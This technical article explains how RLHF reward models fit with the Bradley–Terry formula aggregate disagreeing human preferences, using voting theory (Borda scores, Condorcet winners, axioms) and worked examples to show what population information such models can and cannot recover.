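# Can reward models recover how preferences are distributed in a population?

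## What is to be recovered, and from which data?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To build one, developers of language models have people compare responses, then fit the function so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developers treat the score as a measure of the response's quality and train their language models to write responses that score higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

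The people who make these comparisons disagree; one reader wants a short answer and another a thorough one. Developers nevertheless usually merge everyone's comparisons and fit a single function to them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the reward model as trained on "aggregate pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers". A developer who later wants to know how opinion divides, for instance how large a minority dislikes the model's style, can look at the fitted scores or the comparisons themselves. How much of this information either contains is a question for both statistics and voting theory, because merged comparisons amount to a large set of two-candidate votes.

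### How developers collect comparisons

In the basic task, called a pairwise comparison, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Many interfaces also let the labeller grade how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie in its early work. Developers usually keep only which response won, so reward models are seldom trained on the grades.

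Labellers sometimes rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, they ranked K responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*). A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons. Anyone can reconstruct the ranking if those six are kept together and attributed to one labeller, but not if they are pooled with other comparisons without a record of who made each one.

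Human labels are expensive, and Lambert puts the price at one to ten dollars or more per prompt in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook. Developers also want judgements on responses from their current model, so they keep needing new labels. They tend to spread the budget over many prompts, and a given pair of responses usually gets one label or a handful. A single label gives almost no information about how a population divides over that pair, so the network has to rely on labels for similar prompts and responses.

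Much of the theory removes this obstacle by assumption and supposes that every pair has unlimited labels. What one would then know about a pair is its win rate, the share of the population that prefers one given response to the other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from records of a prompt, a winner and a loser. For a fixed prompt, their definition comes to

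$$w(A,B)=\frac{P(A\text{ wins over }B)}{P(A\text{ wins over }B)+P(B\text{ wins over }A)},$$

where each P is the frequency of that record in the data. The denominator is the frequency with which the pair came up at all, so the division cancels the developer's choice of which pairs to show. Pukdee and colleagues argue that these rates are the preference information in comparison data, whatever process produced the choices.

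### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from win rates to scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of y winning over y′ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

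Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%, but no finite gap gives 100%.

Suppose the data hold n comparisons, and that in the i-th of them response $y_i^+$ won over $y_i^-$ on prompt $x_i$. Maximum likelihood selects the function r with the highest value of

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

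Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the common implementation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters by gradient methods on small batches of comparisons.

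The likelihood depends only on differences between scores. Adding 2 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted win rates nor the fit, so scores of −2 and 3 mean the same as scores of 0 and 5. Theorists remove this ambiguity by convention. Zhu and colleagues, for example, require the model's parameters to sum to zero. Because the added constant can differ between prompts, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that people liked the first response more.

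A predicted win rate of 0.6 can also mean two things. Every labeller might be unsure about the pair and pick A six times in ten, or six labellers in ten might firmly prefer A while the other four firmly prefer B. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula implicitly assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so they can disagree only through hesitation or error. The analysis of populations instead assumes that each person has settled preferences and answers by them, so the win rate is the share of people who prefer A. Real labels reflect both individual inconsistency and differences between people, and the two can't be separated from data with only one label per person for each pair.

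### Reward models in current training

Classic RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations, which are prompts with good responses that people wrote. They then collect comparisons of the model's own responses and fit the reward model to them. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to raise the average score. Early large systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation for this stage. A penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the scores. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, omits the separate reward model but still fits the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the score with a quantity computed from the policy's own probabilities.

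Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls this method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the dominant post-training paradigm for reasoning. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a check for correctness does not measure helpfulness, tone or style. For open-ended tasks, a language model can instead grade the response against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards as a form of reinforcement learning, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubric rewards matter in large-scale training. A language model can also make the comparisons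 in place of human labellers, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents as a way to avoid the bottleneck of human annotation. According to Lambert, such AI feedback became the default, at less than a cent per prompt, although leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of each the latest models use.

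A reward model fit to an AI judge's choices has the same mathematical form as one fit to human choices, but it is based on the judge's win rates. Any conclusion about people then depends on how closely the judge's choices match people's.

### Populations as shares of rankings

A ranking is one person's ordering of the n responses to a prompt, from best to worst. There are n! complete rankings, which is 6 for three responses and more than 3.6 million for ten. A preference profile lists the ranking of every member of the population, and it is complete when every ranking includes all n responses.

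Suppose five people rank responses A, B and C. Persons 1, 3 and 4 rank them A, B, C, and persons 2 and 5 rank them B, C, A. Without the names, we know only that three people gave the first ranking, two gave the second, and nobody gave any of the other four possible rankings. Dividing these counts by five gives shares of 60%, 40% and four zeros. The preference distribution consists of these shares, one for each of the n! possible rankings of n responses, and they add up to 1. It shows exactly what share of people hold each ranking, but not who they are or how many people there are. Pooled comparisons also lack names, but they lose more information, because only the name linked a person's answer about A and B to the same person's answer about B and C.

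This description is idealised because it assumes each person has a stable, consistent ranking. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course warns that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive, so a person may have no consistent ranking. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Where strength matters, the preference distribution instead gives the share of people who hold each possible reward function. Recovery is easier when rankings are stable and consistent, so failure in that case is more informative than success.

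Two small populations serve as running examples. In both, people rank three answers from best to worst: A is one line, B is a paragraph and C is a full page. In the 60/40 population, 60% of people rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. In the reversed-pair population, half rank them A, B, C because they prefer shorter answers, and half rank them C, B, A because they prefer longer ones.

| Population | A over B | A over C | B over C | First choices (A, B, C) |
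|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| Reversed pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The win rate of one response over another is the total share of the population whose rankings place the first above the second. Both groups in the 60/40 population rank B above C, so B's win rate over C is 1.0. In the reversed-pair population, the two halves disagree about every pair of responses, so every win rate is 0.5.

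Voting theory offers more than one way to pick a best response from such a table. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against the other responses. In the 60/40 population, B has the highest score at (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7, followed by A at (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 and C at (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Here it is A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The two criteria disagree because Borda scores depend on the size of each victory, while the Condorcet criterion depends only on which response the majority prefers. Either choice is defensible, since A is the favourite of most people but the last choice of everyone else, while B is everyone's first or second choice.

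Some populations have no Condorcet winner. In the reversed-pair population, every contest is a tie. In another population, one third of the people rank the options A, B, C, one third rank them B, C, A, and one third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it occurs even though each person's preferences are consistent.

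### What a developer might want to know

Saying that a reward model "captures the population's preferences" can mean that it recovers any of several quantities. The least demanding is the set of win rates. A developer who wants to choose whichever of two responses more users prefer needs only their win rate. Head-to-head evaluations also measure win rates. In arena-style tests, two models answer the same prompt and judges vote for one of the answers.

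First-choice shares instead measure how many people would pick each response out of the whole set. If a product always gives the same answer, that answer's first-choice share is the fraction of users who get the answer they would have chosen. If the product varies its answers, a developer might want each one to appear about as often as people favour it. First-choice shares do not determine win rates. If the 60% in the 60/40 population ranked the responses A, C, B instead, the first-choice shares would stay at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but the win rate of B over C would fall from 1.0 to 0.4. Inferring first choices from win rates is doubtful because people who compare only two responses at a time are never asked for their favourite among three or more.

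The whole preference distribution determines both first-choice shares and win rates. A's first-choice share is the sum of the shares of all rankings with A at the top, and its win rate over B is the sum of the shares of all rankings with A above B. The distribution also contains information that can't be read directly from either quantity, such as how many people would rank a given response last, or whether the same people are dissatisfied with several responses. A developer needs to know this before deciding whether one model can serve everybody or different groups need different models. Liu and colleagues consider the choice of target the central statistical challenge that disagreement raises. They ask whether to estimate an average utility, a utility for each subgroup or each person, or some robust aggregate, and when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to determine it.

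### Losses in the model and gaps in the data

An attempt to recover any of these quantities from a reward model can fail at two points. One is misspecification, which means that the true win rates lie outside what the fitted model can represent. In the 60/40 population, A wins over B and over C at the same rate, 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B and C must then have equal scores, which implies that people split evenly between them, but everybody prefers B to C. The comparisons contain this preference, but the model cannot represent all three win rates at once.

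For the reversed-pair population, the formula with three equal scores exactly reproduces all three win rates of 0.5. A population in which all six rankings were equally common would produce the same win rates, so neither the scores nor the pooled comparisons can show which population produced them. This is a failure of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same. A preference distribution is identified if it is the only one compatible with unlimited data of the given kind.

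Both failures persist even when every pair has a million labels. They are also separate from whether the labellers resemble the eventual users, a question Lambert's textbook raises about the professional workforces that now produce much of the data. A developer can fix misspecification by fitting a more flexible model to the same comparisons. Fixing a failure of identification requires a different kind of data, or an assumption about the population strong enough to rule out the alternatives.

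## What does maximum likelihood return when people disagree?

No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three win rates of the 60/40 population, but maximum likelihood returns scores for it all the same. To find out which, take one prompt with n responses and let the score of each response take any value, whatever the other scores are. Write $w_{ij}$ for the win rate of response i over response j, and $q_{ij}$ for the share of all comparisons that pair these two. With unlimited labels, the average log-likelihood of a comparison is

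$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\big[w_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+w_{ji}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\big].$$

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

At the maximum, the derivative of ℓ with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the two win rates of a pair add up to 1, so each pair that contains response k contributes $q_{kj}[w_{kj}-\sigma(r_k-r_j)]$ to the derivative for $r_k$. Setting the sum of these terms to zero gives the first-order condition:

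$$\sum_{j\neq k} q_{kj}\,w_{kj}=\sum_{j\neq k} q_{kj}\,\sigma(r_k-r_j)\qquad\text{for every response }k.$$

The left side is how often k wins in the data, as a share of all comparisons. The right side is how often the model predicts that k wins. Maximum likelihood makes these two totals equal for each response, but the predicted win rates for individual pairs can all be wrong if the errors cancel.

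This happens in the 60/40 population. Suppose the developer compares all three pairs equally often. A's two win rates add up to 1.2, B's to 1.4 and C's to 0.4, and the predicted rates must have the same sums. With C's score fixed at 0, A's score is about 1.24 and B's is about 1.55.

| Pair | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

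Each of the model's predictions is off by about 18 percentage points. It predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do, so it gets the majority wrong. It overestimates the share who prefer A to C by the same margin.

Other populations have the same totals. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses B, A, C; 20% rank them A, B, C; 20% rank them A, C, B; and 20% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are 0.4 for A over B, 0.8 for A over C and 0.8 for B over C, so the totals for A, B and C are again 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4. Maximum likelihood returns the same scores as before, although 60% of this population prefers B to A. A developer could distinguish the two populations using the comparisons, but not using the scores alone. More information is lost as the number of responses grows. Ten responses have 45 win rates, but the fitted scores depend only on ten totals, of which nine are independent.

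### The Borda order

When the developer compares all pairs equally often, the weights $q_{kj}$ cancel. Add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if each response also met itself:

$$\tfrac12+\sum_{j\neq k}w_{kj}=F(r_k),\qquad\text{where } F(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(t-r_j).$$

F is the same increasing function for every response, so a response with a larger sum of win rates has a higher fitted score. That sum is n − 1 times the Borda score, so the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda score. In the 60/40 population, they rank B above A.

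Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result for data with "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the labeller's identity and, when a developer merges comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, the instruction the labeller followed. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and unrestricted scores. It also adds a small penalty on the squares of the scores, because the likelihood can otherwise keep rising as a score grows without limit, for instance when everybody ranks one response first. The penalty only adds another increasing term to F, so the order remains the same. The connection is older than language models, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*,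 also credit a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues on Borda voting.

A Borda score counts how many people prefer a response and ignores how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to provide less of it. This benefits the majority a little but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant. If people reported their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would return each response's average utility, which reflects how much people care.

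The average and the Borda score can disagree even when no group is in the majority. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally large types of reader. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries have the highest Borda score because, under the paper's numbers, they win about 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the other two lengths.

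Borda's rule also rewards dishonest answers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers may misreport their preferences to influence the reward model. In the 60/40 population, the larger group could claim to rank the responses A, C, B, which would lower B's Borda score from 0.7 to 0.4 and put A in first place. The developer would then be fitting the reward model to preferences that the population doesn't hold.

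### The closest Bradley–Terry win rates

Pukdee and colleagues describe the same fit as the solution to an approximation problem. Write $p_{ij}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ for a predicted win rate. They prove that maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,D(w_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}),\qquad D(w\,\|\,p)=w\log\frac{w}{p}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-p}.$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability w and one with probability p. If a forecaster predicts the labels for one pair, and the penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it, then D is the average extra penalty per label for forecasting p when the true rate is w. It is zero when p equals w and infinite if the forecaster gives zero probability to a label that does occur. Maximum likelihood therefore returns the Bradley–Terry win rates closest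 to the true ones by this measure, with more weight on pairs that come up more often. If some set of scores reproduces every win rate exactly, the minimum is zero and the fit recovers those rates.

In the 60/40 population, the scores with the lowest average divergence, 0.111, put B first. Among scores that don't put B above A, the best ones tie the two and have an average divergence of 0.116. A developer who judges reward models by the likelihood of held-out comparisons would hardly notice this difference of 0.005, even though the rankings differ.

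Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data, where they knew the true win rates. They started from win rates that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, then altered them so that no scores could reproduce them while the closest scores stayed the same. As they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, networks trained on either version approached the same scores. The typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data but only to 6.6 points on the altered data, where misspecification accounts for part of the error.

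### The choice of pairs

The weights $q_{ij}$ come from how the developer samples pairs, not from people's preferences. If a perfect fit exists, the weights don't affect the result, because the divergence can be zero for every pair at once. Otherwise, they determine how errors on different pairs are traded off.

Suppose the 60/40 population's preferences stay the same, but the developer now compares A with B ten times as often as either of them with C. The scores become about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B, almost exactly the earlier scores with A and B exchanged. The predicted win rate of A over B rises from 42% to 58%, and A moves into first place. The two scores are equal when the developer compares A with B exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, and A ranks first above that ratio.

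Such an imbalance doesn't require any deliberate choice. If developers draw both responses from a language model that rarely writes a full page, C will rarely appear, and most of the informative pairs will be A against B. For a model that writes C a tenth as often as A or B, the ratio is exactly ten to one. Shirali and colleagues give the general rule for this kind of sampling. Let $D_j$ be the probability that the model writes response j. The weight of a pair is then proportional to $D_kD_j$, the factor $D_k$ cancels from the first-order condition for k, and the earlier argument goes through with a weighted Borda score:

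$$B_k=\sum_{j} D_j\,w_{kj},\qquad w_{kk}=\tfrac12.$$

This is the probability that a random person prefers k to a response sampled from the model. The result is for direct preference optimisation, whose implied scores follow the same rule.

In one of their examples, two equally large types of people judge three responses. The first type prefers the first response and the second type prefers the second. When the third response makes up 2% of the samples, the fit ranks the second response highest, but at 4% it ranks the first highest. This reversal happens even with infinite data and every pair covered. They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as responses and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and others. The Borda winner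 under uniform sampling was only the second or third preference of each group, and a moderate change in the sampling produced a different winner. They chose this question as an illustration, but report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

A ranking of responses by fitted score therefore depends on both the population and the model that wrote the responses. Developers who collect fresh comparisons as their model improves also change which alternatives each response is compared with. If the new scores differ from the old ones, people's preferences may have shifted, or only the sampling may have changed.

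### Scores as a distribution over responses

There is a more ambitious way to read the scores. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that an annotator carries an implicit distribution p* over responses and prefers A to B with probability

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A)+p^*(B)}.$$

Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with p* in place of the exponentiated score. If annotators follow the rule and every pair has some chance of appearing, the best reward function satisfies $e^{r(y)}\propto p^*(y)$, so a developer can recover p* by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total. Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated annotator whose distribution over the numbers from −10 to 10 had two peaks of different height and width. A small network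 trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered both peaks.

The running example doesn't support reading the same numbers as the population's first-choice shares, which would mean that a response with 40% of the total is the favourite of 40% of people.

| 60/40 population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True first-choice shares | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| From scores, equal sampling | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| From scores, A–B ten times as often | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

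Under equal sampling, the scores suggest that B is the most common favourite and that 11% of people like C best, although C is nobody's favourite. The second set of scores is closer to the truth for A and B, but only because the developer happened to oversample the right pair.

Maximum likelihood can give the wrong share of first choices even when the model fits perfectly. The 60/40 population violates the Luce rule, so misspecification could explain the error there. In the reversed-pair population, however, three equal scores fit perfectly and give each response one third, although half the people rank the one-line answer first, half rank the full page first, and nobody ranks the paragraph first.

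Dumoulin and colleagues start from a single annotator, and p* describes that annotator's hesitation between responses. Pooled win rates may instead reflect disagreement among annotators who each have firm preferences, in which case the share who rank each response first need not be proportional to $e^r$. Dumoulin and colleagues also show that a wrong assumption about annotators' behaviour can lead to badly tuned models, which they take as a sign that pairwise methods could have trouble with annotators of diverse viewpoints.

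### Majorities and unanimous preferences

Even if the scores don't give shares, they might still reflect basic facts about a population's preferences. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has axioms that require a ranking to reflect such facts. Pareto optimality requires one response to rank above another if everybody prefers it. If majority preferences form a ranking without ties or cycles, pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return that ranking.

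With unrestricted scores and equal sampling, maximum likelihood ranks responses by Borda score, so it satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. If everybody prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A has the higher Borda score. Pairwise majority consistency fails in the 60/40 population, where the majority ranking is A, B, C but the fit returns B, A, C.

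Real reward models have to score responses they have never seen, so their scores cannot be set independently for each response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) covers linear reward models, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features and training adjusts only the weights. This corresponds to freezing a network and fitting its last layer. Each person's ranking is also assumed to come from such a weighted sum. Under these conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit violates both axioms, as does the fit for any other loss function in a broad convex class, even when everyone gives a complete ranking and every pair is compared equally often.

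Surprisingly, maximum likelihood can violate Pareto optimality by scoring a response below one that both groups like less. In the counterexample, responses have two features, and a, b and c have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first group, 60% of the population, values both features equally and ranks the responses a, b, c. The second group only wants less of the first feature, so it ranks them c, b, a. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores for a, b and c are about 0.54, 0.27 and 0, which require weights of about 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second. Now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature, and its gain in the second feature is a little larger than that loss, so both groups prefer it to c. But if the copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted weights barely change, and the copy of c scores lower than c because it has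 less of the first feature.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the violation as the result of a limited budget. When people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction lowers the likelihood, which keeps the weights small. The pairs that come up often or have very different features then influence the weights most. The response c and its copy are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely lowers the likelihood.

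A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, within suitable limits on the parameters. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model grows, so a large enough model can handle any particular set of responses. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers of fixed size. Changing the data works better, since they show that Pareto optimality holds for linear reward models when the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often. However, they describe this setting as idealised, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even there.

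How much these failures matter depends on the use. Unanimity is rare in a large population, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge, and they apply their results mainly to a handful of written principles, treating each as a voter. The failure on majorities is more relevant to populations, and it occurs even when the reward model is unrestricted. It may not be a defect if the goal is a compromise. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that pairwise majority consistency can make the outcome jump from one group's preferences to the other's when a group grows from 49% to 51%, and many people would prefer something in between. But a developer who wants to learn what the majority prefers can't determine it from the scores.

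One repair Ge and colleagues consider is to replace the individual labels for each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting. For linear models, this secures pairwise majority consistency but still violates Pareto optimality. It also loses information about how the population divides, because majorities of 51% and 99% produce the same label. Ge and colleagues construct a separate voting rule that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm with fewer violations of the two axioms than the linear Bradley–Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data.

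### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates these axioms. Because labels are expensive, they assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses to a prompt, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. The Borda score then amounts to a count of wins. Among n responses, one that wins all its comparisons has n − 1 wins and every other has at most n − 2, so the fit puts it first. Xiao and colleagues conclude that under this assumption reward modelling always finds a Condorcet winner if there is one, and returns the majority ranking if that exists.

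The proof is sound, but it defines win rates as proportions of the comparisons in the dataset. Its Condorcet winner is therefore the winner among the observed labels, which can easily differ from the winner in the population when each pair has one label.

Suppose a different random person from the 60/40 population labels each of the three pairs. A beats B with probability 0.6 and beats C with probability 0.6, so it wins both comparisons and gets the highest score 36% of the time. B always beats C and beats A with probability 0.4, so it gets the highest score 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The labels then form a cycle and all three scores are equal, although the population's majority preferences have no cycle. The fit therefore ranks A, the population's Condorcet winner, first less often than B. If a single person labels all three pairs,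 the fit ranks that person's favourite first, which is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

These figures also assume a separate fit for every prompt, but a real reward model generalises across prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts divide people in the same 60/40 way, and the network gives each type of answer (one line, a paragraph or a full page) roughly the same score on every prompt. The thousand single labels for each kind of pair then act like a thousand labels for one pair. Their averages approach 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and B comes first again. The guarantee therefore applies to a model that fits each prompt separately, and it weakens as the model generalises.

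Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely a by-product of labelling budgets. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they recommend using the majority label, which Ge and colleagues studied. They prove that, with unrestricted scores and complete rankings, this method satisfies Pareto optimality as well as the majority axioms. In the 60/40 population, it would put A first, provided that each pair has enough labels for the observed majority to match the real one.

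## Which populations does a single reward function fail to represent?

When three random people from the 60/40 population each label a different pair, any cycle in their labels runs in the same direction, because nobody prefers C to B. Bradley–Terry scores would make cycles in both directions equally likely. Comparing how often cycles run in each direction therefore gives an exact test of whether any single reward function can reproduce a population's win rates.

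### The log-odds test

The log-odds of a win rate w are log(w/(1 − w)). They are 0 at a win rate of 50%, about 0.41 at 60% and about 2.2 at 90%, and they are negative below 50%. Write $L_{ij}$ for the log-odds of response i over response j. Log-odds undo the logistic function, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when $L_{ij}=r_i-r_j$ for every pair. The score gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the log-odds must add up in the same way for every triple:

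$$L_{ij}+L_{jk}=L_{ik}.$$

If every triple passes the test and no win rate is exactly 0 or 1, there are scores whose differences equal the log-odds. We can choose any response as the reference, label it 1, and give it a score of 0. Each other response i gets its log-odds against the reference, $L_{i1}$, as its score. The difference between the scores of i and j is then $L_{i1}+L_{1j}$, which equals $L_{ij}$ because the triple passes the test.

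The condition can also be written without logarithms:

$$w_{AB}\,w_{BC}\,w_{CA}=w_{BA}\,w_{CB}\,w_{AC}.$$

Each side is the probability that three independent labellers, one for each pair, produce a cycle in a given direction. Shirali and colleagues compare these two probabilities to show that a mixture of groups can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each group follows it. The comparison also works for unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. In the 60/40 population, the left side is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.4 × 0 × 0.6 = 0. The Bradley–Terry model can't match these values even if its scores grow without limit, because under the model the two products are equal for any scores.

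The test becomes harder to pass as the number of responses grows. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates but only n − 1 independent score gaps, so the win rates must satisfy (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 conditions. That is one condition for three responses and 36 for ten.

A developer can check these conditions only on pairs that labellers have compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the version for incomplete data, which requires the log-odds to sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs. If the compared pairs form no loops, any win rates meet this requirement. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt has no loops within a prompt, so a perfect fit to it is no evidence that the population follows the Bradley–Terry model.

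### Independent winners and losers

Pukdee and colleagues express the same condition in terms of how the records arise. Suppose that, for a given prompt x, the winning response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the losing response comes independently from another, $p_-$. They prove that the win rates then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

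Conversely, if the win rates follow the model, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same win rates.

For example, suppose the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loser is A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. We ignore draws in which both are the same response. "A beat B" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and "B beat A" has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds of A over B are 2.5. The odds of B over C are also 2.5. The odds of A over C are 0.25/0.04 = 6.25, which is 2.5 squared, so the log-odds of A over C equal the sum of the other two log-odds.

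Independent draws cannot produce the records of the 60/40 population. C sometimes wins, because 40% of people prefer it to A, and B sometimes loses, because 60% prefer A to it. Independent draws would therefore sometimes produce a record in which C beat B, but nobody in the population prefers C to B.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing whether the winning and losing responses are independent to check if Bradley–Terry fits. They warn that it may be a poor model when someone has made the winning response by editing the losing one, since the two are then closely related. They acknowledge that independence is difficult to test in high-dimensional data. Dependence can also come solely from how the developer chooses pairs. If the developer only compares responses of similar length, the winner's length predicts the loser's, even if the win rates fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

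Developers can also enforce independence by design, for example by taking all winners from a strong language model and all losers from a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, but the scores describe the difference between the two language models and contain no information about how people's preferences differ.

### Cycles and opposed groups

A population split equally among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B fails the log-odds test by a wide margin. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, forming a Condorcet cycle. Each win rate of 2/3 has log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69, so the sum around the cycle is about 2.08 instead of zero.

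If the developer compares the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so maximum likelihood gives all three the same score. The fitted model predicts a 50% win rate where the true rate is 2/3. The average divergence, which measures the cost of this error per comparison, is

$$\tfrac23\log\frac{2/3}{1/2}+\tfrac13\log\frac{1/3}{1/2}\approx 0.057.$$

If the developer samples some pairs more often than others, the choice of pairs decides the ranking. Comparing A with B more often than the other pairs puts A first and B last. By symmetry, the developer could put B or C first by oversampling a different pair.

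A single reward function can also fail to represent a population whose preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that 70% of people give A, B and C the scores 4, 2 and 0, and 30% give them the scores 0, 2 and 4. Each person chooses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their scores, so a single reward function fits each group by itself. In the larger group, A beats B 88% of the time and C 98% of the time. In the smaller group, these rates are 12% and 2%. When the groups are pooled, A beats B 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65%, of the time. B beats C at the same rate, and A beats C about 69% of the time.

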